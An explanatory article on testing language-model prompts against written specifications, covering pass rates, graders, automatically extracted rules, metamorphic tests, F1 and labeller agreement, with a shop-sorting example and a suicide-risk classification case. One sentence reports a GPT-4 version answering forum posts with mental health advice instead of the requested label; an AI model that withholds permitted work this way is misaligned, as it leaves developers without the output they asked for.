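# Testing prompts by their outputs against specified expected behaviour

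## What it means to test a prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives it to make it do a task, such as summarising a report or deciding which department should handle a complaint. The prompt includes any fixed instructions and any examples of good answers. Most people write a prompt for a single use and read the reply, but software built on a language model may send the same prompt thousands of times a day with different material in it, and nobody reads most of the replies. Developers can find out whether such a prompt works by testing it, which means running it on many inputs and checking the outputs against a written statement of what they should be.

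In a product the text that reaches the model usually has two authors. The developer writes standing instructions, the system prompt, which come before everything a user writes. The user then types a message. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers from the company that makes ChatGPT, compares the developer's instructions to a function definition in a programming language and the user's message to the arguments. Developers often write a prompt as a template, meaning fixed text with slots that the software fills in each time. Here is one for an imaginary online shop, with its slot in braces:

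> You sort messages that customers send to an online shop. Put the message below into one of four categories: Billing, Delivery, Fault or Other. Reply with the name of the category and nothing else.
>
> Message: {message}

The model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks one according to those probabilities. That token joins the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. The probability of a whole output $y$, given a filled-in prompt $x$, is the product of the steps:

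$$P(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

A prompt and an input determine a probability distribution over outputs, and each reply is one draw from it. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The model might give "Fault" a probability of 0.80, "Billing" 0.17 and everything else the remaining 0.03, including "Fault" with a stray full stop. The tester wants to know the total probability of the acceptable outputs. They can't tell this from the prompt alone, but they can estimate it from repeated runs, where a run is one generation of an output.

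Many services let developers reduce the randomness of token selection with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which should make every run identical, but outputs can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to the way servers group many users' requests into batches. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits of the result, and the batch size affects that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks. Some newer models do not offer the setting. Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out of requests to its model Claude Fable 5.2, and Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error for any value but the default, according to Anthropic's release notes. Testers should assume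 that outputs vary from run to run, though how much they vary has to be measured.

### Reading a prompt and running it

Inspection means judging whether a prompt is clear and complete by reading it, without running it. OpenAI's guide lists the usual parts of a system prompt (the assistant's identity, its instructions, examples, and background information), and this list can serve as a checklist. The shop's prompt has instructions but no examples. A careful reader will also notice that "Fault" could mean a faulty kettle or a faulty website, and that it's unclear where a message should go if it complains of both a double charge and a late parcel. Finding these gaps takes two minutes and needs no data.

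Testing means running the prompt on many inputs and grading the outputs. It can reveal behaviour that few readers would think to look for. For example, the model might answer a French message with "Livraison", or file everything that contains the word "refund" under Billing. But a test can only reveal problems that its inputs trigger. If none of the shop's test messages mentions two problems at once, the tests won't reveal the gap that the reader spotted in two minutes, however many times the shop runs them.

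Dingler (2026) argues in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that nobody can derive a prompt's behaviour from reading its text. The paper's appendix compares two prompts for summarising support tickets. A person types one into a chat window and judges it by a single reply. The other comes with a specification, test cases and rules for passing or failing. The instructions to the model could be identical, so a reader who sees only the words cannot tell which prompt someone has shown to work. Dingler seems right that reading cannot establish that a prompt works, but how often a good reader guesses correctly is a separate, empirical question.

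### The parts of a test

A test starts from a specification, a written statement of which inputs the prompt must handle and what its outputs must be like. The shop's specification might read as follows.

- The inputs are messages from the contact form, in English, including empty ones.
- Every output is exactly one of the four category names.
- Damaged or non-working goods count as Fault, even when the customer wants a refund.
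- On at least 95% of messages, the category matches the one that the shop's staff chose.

An output rule is a requirement that someone can check on a single output, such as "exactly one of the four names". The 95% requirement applies to a whole collection of outputs. Dingler argues that specifications for prompts will typically need such statistical clauses, since no developer can promise anything about every possible reply. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* gives "safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion. Its better version is that a content filter flags fewer than 0.1% of outputs in 10,000 trials for toxicity, which lets people agree on whether the criterion has been met.

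Next come the test cases. Each is one input together with what the tester expects of the output.

| Message | Expected output |
|---|---|
| You charged my card twice for one order. | Billing |
| Tracking says delivered, but nothing has come. | Delivery |
| The kettle arrived cracked and I want my money back. | Fault |
| Do you have a shop in Leeds? | Other |

A labelled set is a collection of cases whose right answers people have supplied. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (an "eval" is a test of this kind) says that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good case. The article also recommends including cases on both sides of a boundary. For the shop, the set should include refund requests that belong under Billing as well as ones that belong under Fault, because otherwise a prompt that sends every refund request to Fault would look perfect.

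Anthropic's advice on how many cases to collect differs between two documents. The article on agents calls 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures a great start, because early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough to show in a small sample. The guide to success criteria recommends many cases with slightly cruder automatic grading over a few graded by hand. A developer can follow both by starting with a small set and adding cases as the remaining faults get rarer.

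The grader is whatever decides whether an output passes. It can be code, a person, or another language model with instructions to judge (an "LLM judge"). Sorting messages needs only a line of code that compares the output with the label, but someone still has to decide how strict the comparison should be. OpenAI's *Working with evals* uses a task similar to the shop's, sorting IT support tickets into Hardware, Software and Other, and its grader passes an output only if it matches the label exactly. The grader in Anthropic's guide, in an example about the mood of tweets, ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces. If the label is "Billing", the reply "billing" would fail OpenAI's check and pass Anthropic's. Which check is right depends on whether the software that receives the category is case-sensitive, and the specification should settle that before anyone writes the grader.

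Grading yields a pass rate, which is the share of outputs, or of test cases, that meet the specification. If the shop runs 200 messages three times each and 30 of the 600 outputs fail, the pass rate over outputs is 95%. When a case must pass on all three runs to count, the pass rate over cases is also 95% if the same ten messages fail every time, but 85% if thirty different messages fail once each. Ten messages that always fail suggest a missing rule or a wrong label, while thirty that fail occasionally suggest inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between answers.

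These parts are much the same whatever tool a developer uses. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026 and pointed users to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. OpenAI (2026) describes both as having the same parts: test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria.

### The cycle

Testing a prompt is a loop in which the developer specifies the expected behaviour, tests the prompt, works out why any failures happened, revises the prompt and tests again. OpenAI likens this to behaviour-driven development, in which programmers state how software should behave before they write it.

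Diagnosing failures takes more judgement than the rest of testing. Suppose the first version of the shop's prompt fails on eleven messages, and nine of them come from customers who want their money back for damaged goods. The staff labelled these nine messages Fault, but the model labelled them Billing. The template omits the rule about damaged goods, so the obvious fix is to add it. But a failure can also have a cause outside the prompt. If the staff disagree about how to label such messages, the labels need work, and rewording the prompt won't help. If the model had output "Fault (damaged item)", the category would have been right but the format wrong, which needs a different fix. Someone has to read the failing outputs to distinguish these cases, because the pass rate only shows how many messages failed.

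After the revision, the developer reruns all the cases, including those that passed before. The model may apply a new sentence about damaged goods to unrelated messages, such as a complaint about "a fault on my invoice". A behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it is a regression, and the developer can catch it only by rerunning the old cases.

Each round also fits the prompt more closely to the cases the developer can see. Dingler calls prompt-writing without any unseen cases "manual overfitting", because the developer improves the prompt against a handful of visible examples, and success on those is weak evidence of how it will handle the next thousand messages. The developer therefore sets aside a held-out set, a group of test cases that stay unseen while the prompt is being written and are used for the final estimate of its performance.

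Writing test cases can also change the specification. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how a system should treat unusual inputs. Writing a test case forces them to choose one interpretation. The shop may discover that it hasn't decided where an empty message belongs only when somebody has to write down the expected output.

### Why tests for ordinary code do not carry over unchanged

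Some of this testing predates prompts. In 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, took behavioural testing from software engineering, where it means checking a system's outputs without looking at its inner workings, and applied it to language models under the name CheckList. CheckList combined simple cases with known answers, changes to an input that should leave the output the same, and changes that should move the output in a known direction. It used templates with slots to generate the cases in bulk. The models it tested each did one fixed job and had no prompt to revise, so the work is now historical background.

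People now commonly compare prompts to software. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), which draws on interviews with 20 developers, argues that some prompts are programs and that writing them is a distinct kind of programming. But testing a prompt differs in nearly every respect from testing a simple function, such as one that adds 20% tax to a price. For that function, a programmer can specify that an input of 100 must return 120. One run shows whether it does, and the result holds until somebody edits the code.

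Because outputs vary, a prompt can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. Programmers call such a test flaky and normally try to get rid of it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Promptware Engineering* that a prompt should instead pass if it succeeds in a set share of several runs, such as 80%. They concede that this reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

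Often there is also no single right output to compare with. The shop's sorting prompt doesn't have this problem, but a prompt that writes a reply to the customer does, because thousands of different replies would be acceptable. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that a check of the form "expected equals actual" doesn't work in such cases. Of the substitutes they discuss, a model that scores the replies may be biased or inconsistent, and a measure of closeness in meaning needs a cut-off that somebody has to choose. Chen and colleagues consider rephrasing the input and requiring a consistent answer, so that nobody needs to know the right one. But if the answer changes, the tester still has to work out whether the rephrasing or chance caused it.

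Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a prompt for a travel adviser that covers the task and the tone but leaves out visas and bad weather. Developers leave such gaps partly because they expect a model to fill them with common sense, as a person would. Some missing requirements apply only in certain cases, such as a visa reminder for trips abroad. Others are rarely violated but do great harm when they are, and some are hard to check, such as whether the suggested sights are near one another. A conventional program will sometimes crash when it meets a case its author forgot, which alerts the developer, but Chen and colleagues observe that a language model tends to reply anyway.

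Finally, the model can change while the prompt stays the same. OpenAI advises developers to tie a product to a dated snapshot of a model and to rerun their tests whenever they upgrade. In Dingler's example, the developer moves the ticket-summarising prompt unchanged to a newer model. Agreement with the severity rubric drops below the required level, and the failures include a cluster of top-priority tickets that the new model ranks one step too low. Behaviour that the prompt never mentions is especially likely to change, because it depends entirely on the model's defaults.

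All this makes testing more expensive. Dingler points out that a programmer can run a suite of code tests at no charge, whereas every run of a prompt costs money. Running each of the shop's 200 messages three times takes 600 paid requests for every revision. Much of conventional software testing still applies. Ma and colleagues recommend conventional tests for the conventional code around a model, which for the shop is the code that inserts the message into the prompt and the code that reads the category from the reply.

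### Testing a prompt and benchmarking a model

People use "eval" for both prompt testing and benchmarking, which share the same machinery. A developer testing prompts keeps the model fixed and changes the prompt, to find out whether version two sorts the shop's messages better than version one. Benchmarking compares models by giving them all the same prompt, usually with a public set of questions. The FAQ at hamel.dev, a site about evaluating AI products, distinguishes "product-specific" evals from benchmarks of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which products run.

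A score depends on both the prompt and the model. If $S(p, m)$ is the pass rate of prompt $p$ on model $m$, a prompt test compares $S(p_1, m)$ with $S(p_2, m)$, and a benchmark compares $S(p, m_1)$ with $S(p, m_2)$. A model's high place on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how the shop's prompt will perform, because the benchmark uses different inputs, wording and criteria for a right answer. When the developer upgrades the model, the test compares two models, as a benchmark does, but on the shop's own test cases. It is sensible to run the old prompt on the new model before changing the wording, because if both change at once and the pass rate drops, the developer can't tell from the pass rate which change caused it.

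## A part-of-speech prompt and the rules its outputs must follow

Unlike the online shop's prompt, many prompts used in software have no specification, so anyone who wants to test one has to work out the rules from its text. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates this step by having a language model read a prompt, list rules that the outputs should obey, and write test inputs. GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025) describes a command, based on the same method, that creates test cases and a grader from a prompt file.

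The running example in *PromptPex* is a prompt that labels a word with its part of speech. The model receives a sentence, a word from it and a list of 36 tags, such as NN for a singular noun, JJ for an adjective and RB for an adverb. The central instruction is "Return only the part of speech tag." If none of the listed tags fits, the model must return "Unknown", and if it is "unable to tag the word", it must return "CantAnswer". That makes 38 acceptable outputs. For the word "quick" in a sentence about a quick brown fox, the correct output is JJ.

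### Extracting the rules

PromptPex begins by using a model to extract an input specification, a description of the inputs that the prompt should handle. For the tagging prompt, the specification has three parts: the input is a sentence plus a word from that sentence, the sentence is natural language, and the word is a single word. The prompt doesn't mention compounds such as "ice cream", but the third part excludes them. A developer who wants compounds tagged can see from the specification that the prompt needs another sentence.

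Next come the output rules. Shortened, the four for this prompt are:

1. The output is only the tag, with no other text or formatting.
2. If a listed tag fits the word, the output is that tag.
3. If no listed tag fits, the output is "Unknown".
4. If tagging the word is impossible for any reason, the output is "CantAnswer".

Sharma and colleagues want every output rule to be checkable without the input, but only the first of these rules is. Whether the second, third or fourth applies depends on the word. The third and fourth also overlap. For the made-up word "shenative" in one generated test, either "Unknown" or "CantAnswer" would be defensible. The original prompt has the same overlap, but it's easier to notice when the two conditions are on separate lines.

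### Tests from rules and from their opposites

For each rule, PromptPex asks a model to write inputs that satisfy the input specification and put the rule under strain. Three of the results for the tagging prompt were:

- An aura of mystery surrounded them; aura
- The researchers documented carefully; carefully
- This is such a unique perspective; such

A capable model will usually follow a clear rule on an easy input, so PromptPex also writes inverse rules, each contradicting one of the originals. The inverse of rule 1 might require the tag together with the full name of the part of speech. The tool then looks for valid inputs that could lead a model to produce that forbidden behaviour. In one example it chose the word "Play", which can be a noun or a verb, so a model might give two tags. The inverse rules only guide the choice of input, and the prompt under test does not change.

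The input specification limits how adversarial these tests can be. A number or an empty string might produce an interesting reply, but neither is a word from the sentence, so neither is a valid input. Sharma and colleagues, who built the tool, seem to read its three-line specification in two ways. They exclude made-up words from the valid inputs in one passage but praise them as creative valid tests in another.

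A person needs to read generated tests before adding them to a test suite. The documentation for Microsoft's *PromptPex* includes a full set of tests for a different prompt, one for rating a customer's exchange with a chatbot from 1 to 10. In one test, the customer asks about a refund, the chatbot calls the customer an idiot, and the customer then explains how long refunds take, so the speakers are mixed up. Another test contains a polite exchange about an account balance, but its expected output is "Expected error" instead of a score.

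### An instruction with two readings

Given the tagging prompt, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss usually returned only the tag, but sometimes it added the reasoning behind its choice. The older gpt-3.5 often put "Output:" before the tag. Either addition would break a program that looks up the output in a list of 38 strings.

Sharma and colleagues trace the added reasoning to an ambiguity in "Return only the part of speech tag." The obvious reading is that the reply should contain nothing but the tag. But "only" could also contrast the tag with the name of the part of speech, so that the sentence means "return NN, not noun" and allows an explanation. This diagnosis is plausible, and a developer could check it by adding "Do not explain your answer" and rerunning the same tests.

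They also suggest that the first output rule allows an explanation. This is harder to accept, because the rule forbids additional text, which includes an explanation. The extracted rule is stricter than the prompt. If the developer agrees with that rule, its wording belongs in the prompt.

### Compliance and correctness

An output complies if it obeys the rules, and it is correct if it gives the right answer. The last of the three tests above shows the difference. The right tag for "such" is PDT, for predeterminer, a word that comes before an article. Here are some replies that a model might give:

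| Reply | Obeys the rules | Has the right tag |
|---|---|---|
| PDT | Yes | Yes |
| JJ | Yes | No |
| Output: PDT | No | Yes |
| PDT, because it comes before "a" | No | Yes |
| adjective | No | No |

PromptPex automatically checks only compliance. Its grader is a language model that is given the prompt and the output but not the input, and is instructed to ignore any requirement it can't check without the input. It can check whether a reply has the right form, comes from the permitted list, or stays within a length limit, but not whether PDT or JJ is the correct tag here, or whether "Unknown" was a fair response to the word. A model that answered NN to every input would therefore have a perfect compliance score.

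For this prompt, a line of code that checks for the 38 strings would do the grader's job with less computation. A model grader is more useful where a rule needs judgement. For example, another prompt in the evaluation asks for writing in a Shakespearean style, which a simple string comparison can't detect. But without the input, the grader can't check whether a good Shakespearean sonnet is about the subject the user requested. It also couldn't enforce the rule in Microsoft's example that any exchange with inappropriate content must score 1, because it isn't given the exchange.

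Testing correctness requires someone to supply reference answers. Microsoft offers an option to generate them with a chosen model, but comparing outputs with those answers measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes. Compliance tests are still worth running first because they need no labels and catch the failures that stop other software from reading the output.

### How well the generated tests worked

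Sharma and colleagues evaluated PromptPex on 22 prompts and four models, running each test once. They compared it with a baseline they wrote, a detailed instruction for a model to generate diverse and challenging tests directly from the prompt, without first extracting rules. They scored each generator by the share of its tests that led to non-compliant outputs, reasoning that a good test exposes a fault. They conclude that PromptPex consistently exposes more faults than the baseline.

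The paper gives exact rates for a smaller round of testing on eight prompts. The models were OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and three small open models, all now old. The last two columns split PromptPex's tests by the kind of rule that produced them.

| Model | PromptPex | Baseline | From rules | From inverse rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 8% | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| gemma2:9b | 13% | 11% | 4% | 21% |
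| qwen2.5:3b | 28% | 16% | 24% | 32% |
| llama3.2:1b | 51% | 50% | 48% | 56% |

PromptPex has a clear lead on two of the models and almost no lead on the other two. About half of its lead on gpt-4o-mini comes from one prompt, which extracts names and topics from a text. The inverse rules look more useful because they raised the failure rate by an average of 8.5 percentage points, although half of that increase came from gemma2:9b.

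On the tagging prompt, gpt-4o-mini passed every test from both generators. On qwen2.5:3b, 7% of the baseline's tests failed, compared with 2% of PromptPex's. Those percentages are consistent with three failures against one in a suite of about 42 tests, a difference that chance could easily explain with only one run per test. Also, when the grader wrongly marks a good output as bad, the error counts as a fault found by the generator.

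A model classified 89% of the extracted rules as grounded, meaning that the prompt supports them. To check whether the rules captured the whole prompt, Sharma and colleagues built a second prompt from a short statement of the task plus the extracted output rules. They ran the baseline's tests on both prompts and compared the failure rates, which gave an average "spec agreement" of 96.8%.

That second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions between numbers in two lists match, regardless of the numbers' overall size. Suppose each list holds one failure rate per model. If the original prompt failed 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time on four models and the rebuilt prompt failed twice as often on each, the agreement would be 100%. Two prompts can also have the same failure rate while failing on different inputs.

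### What the author forgot to say

The ungrounded rules are often the most useful to read, because each one raises a question the developer may never have considered. One of the prompts sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, but doesn't specify what to do when an article fits two categories, or whether the reply may include an explanation. PromptPex invented rules to fill such gaps.

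The tool can only generate questions about gaps that its model detects, and it can't supply the developer's answers. For example, the tagging prompt doesn't cover a word that appears twice, as in "They play a part in the play". The developer may want only the first occurrence tagged, or both. The prompt doesn't specify which, so no method can extract that rule from it. Tests built from the extracted rules would accept either a verb tag or a noun tag.

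Experiments on incomplete prompts support this. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compared complete prompts with versions that lacked necessary information, in mathematics, medical questions and coding. The complete prompts scored 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points higher. The models rarely detected that something was missing, and automatically rewriting the incomplete prompts helped little on some tasks, so the user had to supply the missing information.

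Repeated runs may miss a gap in a prompt, because the model can choose the same interpretation each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined this on coding tasks, normally generating ten programs per task. Removing details from the descriptions made the programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, but on a large fraction of the incomplete tasks, the model settled on one interpretation every time. If the tagging prompt always returned the tag for the first "play", the developer could not tell from that consistency whether it was the tag they wanted.

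Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits. They collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each of their main prompts stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and the selection rotated so that every requirement appeared in some prompts but not others. A program or a model grader checked the outputs against all 20.

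Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This was more common for requirements about format (70.7%) than for conditional ones (22.9%), such as giving a warning about the weather. A developer who tries a few typical inputs will tend to miss the conditional requirements, because those inputs may not trigger the condition.

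A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. When Yang and colleagues moved prompts between versions of the same model family, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for outputs that were easy to skim, they became 48% less likely between two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024.

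Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating everything. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Current models can probably handle longer lists. Still, more detail doesn't always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) records 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming task but passed when the task's description was less complete.

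The specification should therefore be longer than the prompt. A developer can leave out an instruction for something the model already does and still test for that behaviour. Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state in the prompt, which raised average accuracy by 3.8% and cut prompt length by more than 40%. The search worked because the graders still checked every requirement, including those dropped from the prompt.

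### Turning an aim into a number

Even a complete list of requirements may contain aims that nobody can check. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative. "The model should classify sentiments well" is the bad version. The better one applies to 10,000 varied Twitter posts in a held-out set, and has four parts:

- an F1 score of at least 0.85
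- 99.5% of outputs free of toxic content
- 90% of errors merely inconvenient rather than egregious
- 95% of responses in under 200 milliseconds

F1 combines two measures of how well a classifier finds a particular category. Precision is the share of items placed in the category that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that the classifier found. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

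$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are negative. A prompt labels 120 posts as negative and is right about 80 of them. Its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80, so its F1 for the negative category is 0.73. Its accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is 94%, because it makes 60 mistakes. A prompt that never labelled anything negative would still be 90% accurate, but its F1 for that category would be zero.

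Anthropic's criterion doesn't specify how to combine the F1 scores of the two categories. In this example, the F1 for posts that aren't negative is 0.97. A plain average of the two scores is 0.847, just below the target of 0.85. If the average weights each category by its number of posts, the result is 0.94 and the prompt passes. The plain average makes more sense if negative posts are the ones that matter, as they would be for a company looking for complaints. The developer should record the choice of average in the specification before anyone sees the results.

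Anthropic notes that a real specification would also have to define "inconvenience" and "egregious". The toxicity limit, which permits 50 toxic outputs in 10,000, seems too loose and slightly irrelevant. The classifier may return only four words, so it can't produce anything toxic without breaking that rule. Requiring one of the four words would be simpler and stricter.

A developer might require that all outputs from 2,000 runs of the tagging prompt be among the 38 strings, and that the unweighted average F1 across all tags reach 0.90 on labelled sentences. The first requirement tests compliance and needs no labels. The second tests correctness, and the model that always answers NN would fail it.

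### Tests that need no right answer

Labels cost time and money, and a developer may have thousands of sentences without any. Metamorphic testing offers a partial substitute. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. CheckList's tests of changes that should leave the output alone were of this kind. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two inputs and $f$ is the prompt running on a model, the tester relies on an implication:

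$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ might be "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$", and $R_{\text{out}}$ might be "the two outputs are equivalent". Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement followed from another. It judged that a description of a man playing did not establish that he was performing. This was correct, because he could have been playing at home. Given a paraphrase, it judged that the second statement did follow. Someone who doesn't know which answer is correct can still tell from the contradiction that there is an error.

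Paraphrasing the sentence in the tagging prompt is risky because it might replace "carefully" with "with care" and leave no word to tag. Swapping "researchers" for "surgeons" is safer, since "carefully" remains an adverb. But a model that always answers NN would also pass a test that only checks whether the tag stays the same. To catch it, the developer needs a change that should alter the output, such as asking for the tag of "report" in "She read the report", where it is a noun, and then in "They report every week", where it is a verb.

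Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier research, four of them for part-of-speech tagging. They implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using four tasks other than part-of-speech tagging. On average, 18% of the tests raised an alarm, though the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. They examined 937 alarms by hand and found that about 60% were real faults. Many of the false alarms came from the method itself, because changes meant to preserve a text's meaning sometimes altered it.

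They also compared the method with ordinary testing against labels. Labels exposed more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests caught some that the labels missed, which Cho and colleagues put at 11%. A label covers only the original input, and a model can get that right but fail on a reworded version. So metamorphic tests are worth adding even when labels exist, if someone has time to sort through the false alarms.

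Anthropic applies the idea to a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The test uses several versions of the same question, including "Wut's yur retrn polcy?", converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. One sample group pairs "Can I return this?" with a question about the return window for a jacket, though good answers to those could differ. The sample code also includes each answer's comparison with itself in the average, so two answers with a similarity of zero would still score 50%. A developer who borrows the code should remove those self-comparisons before choosing a pass mark.

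## A classification prompt tested against human labels

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) contains an unusually full record of a prompt tested against human labels. Schulhoff, who had already written a widely used guide to prompting, developed a prompt to detect a warning sign of suicidal crisis in forum posts and logged the steps and their scores.

The sign is entrapment, the feeling of being desperate to escape an unbearable situation while seeing no way out. Two trained coders labelled 221 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for peer support, as showing entrapment or not. Schulhoff worked with 121 of these posts and a short briefing, and the team reserved the other 100 for testing. He recorded 47 steps over about 20 hours.

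### The expert's steps

At first he got no labels at all. The model, a version of GPT-4, responded to the posts with mental health advice, and he had to switch to another version. His first usable prompt contained a ten-line description of entrapment, the post, and the question "Is this entrapment? Yes or no." Its recall was perfect, but only a quarter of the posts it flagged were correct. The main turning points on the development posts were:

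| Prompt | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment only | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Ten labelled posts added as examples | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Project email, "explicitly" rule, one explained example | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| The same without the email | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Email pasted twice, "explicitly" rule, no examples | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| The same with ten explained examples | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.38 |

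Schulhoff added the "explicitly" rule, which limited flags to posts whose writers explicitly said they felt trapped, because the model was flagging too many posts. For the explained examples, he had the model label a post and then asked it why. If the label was wrong, he gave the model the right one and asked it to explain that. His best prompt used ten of these explanations.

The paper's summary of the case swaps two of the final figures, giving a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.38. The step-by-step account gives a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.86, which fits the neighbouring steps. The difference matters because a screening tool with a recall of 0.38 would miss most of the people it was meant to find.

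An F1 of 0.53 is hard to judge without a baseline. One set of scores in Schulhoff's log is consistent only with a test set of 97 posts, 21 of which showed entrapment. Flagging all 97 would give an F1 of 0.36. The first prompt was therefore only slightly better than flagging every post, and the third was no better than that.

### The email pasted in twice

The email was a message Schulhoff had received about the aims of the project, and nobody had written it for a model to read. He pasted it in twice by accident. Most people reading the prompt would advise him to delete the second copy, and probably to replace the names for privacy. He tried both on his best prompt, along with other changes:

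| Change to the best prompt | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| One copy of the email | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Names in the email replaced | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of all the background | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| No email | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Some of the differences found in these ablations, which remove one part of a prompt and measure what changes, may be due to chance. Rerunning the same prompt could change its F1 by up to 0.04, even with the randomness settings at zero. If about 21 of the scored posts showed entrapment, the prompt missed two or three more of them with the second copy of the email deleted, and about eight more with the email deleted altogether. The larger drop is harder to attribute to chance.

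Later work offers a reason why repetition might help. A model processes text from left to right, so it can't use later text when processing the first copy of a passage, but it can use the whole first copy when processing the second. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that repeating the entire prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. When they asked the models to reason step by step, repetition improved results in 5 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22.

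Schulhoff's case doesn't match either condition closely, because he repeated only the background and his best prompt had examples with reasoning. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no significant improvement from repeating only the question, while *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) found gains that peaked at two or three readings. None of this explains why changing the names would matter, and chance seems the most likely answer. The scores come from versions of GPT-4 that newer models have long since overtaken, but the task is still current. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) used annotated data from a 2026 competition on detecting suicide risk.

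The prompt's "explicitly" rule was also wrong, because clinical experts who looked at the posts found that people often express entrapment implicitly. None of the reported steps removes the rule from the best prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues conclude that prompt engineers need to work with people who understand the subject. A clinician could have objected to this rule before anyone ran the prompt.

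### Building a labelled set

A labelled set should start with a random sample of the inputs the prompt will receive in use, because some scores depend on how common each category is. In Schulhoff's data, about a fifth of posts showed entrapment. If his best prompt made errors at the same rates on a general forum where only 1% of posts did, its precision (the share of flagged posts that actually show entrapment) would fall from 38% to about 2%.

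A random sample will contain few rare cases, so the developer adds some deliberately. These might include posts that imply entrapment without using the word "trapped". The set should also include past failures, such as a post about eviction and debt that Schulhoff's model kept wrongly flagging. The developer should score these additions separately from the random sample, since they would otherwise distort the estimate of performance in normal use.

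At least two people should then label the same cases independently, following written rules. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of cases on which they chose the same label, but this can mislead when one label is much more common. Two people who each mark a fifth of posts as positive, entirely at random, will agree on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

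Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared a person's labels with those of model graders on two questions about citations. Agreement was 77.8% on whether a source was relevant and 80.0% on whether it supported the claim. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23 for relevance but 0.60 for support, because chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement on relevance. Two people agreed more closely in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), where their labels matched on 93% of 120 outputs, with a kappa of 0.85.

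The two entrapment coders had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, a similar measure that also works with more than two people. If each coder marked about a fifth of the posts as positive, they disagreed on roughly 20 of the 221. Scoring one coder against the other would then give an F1 of about 0.78, which is a fairer standard for the prompt's 0.53 than a perfect score of 1.

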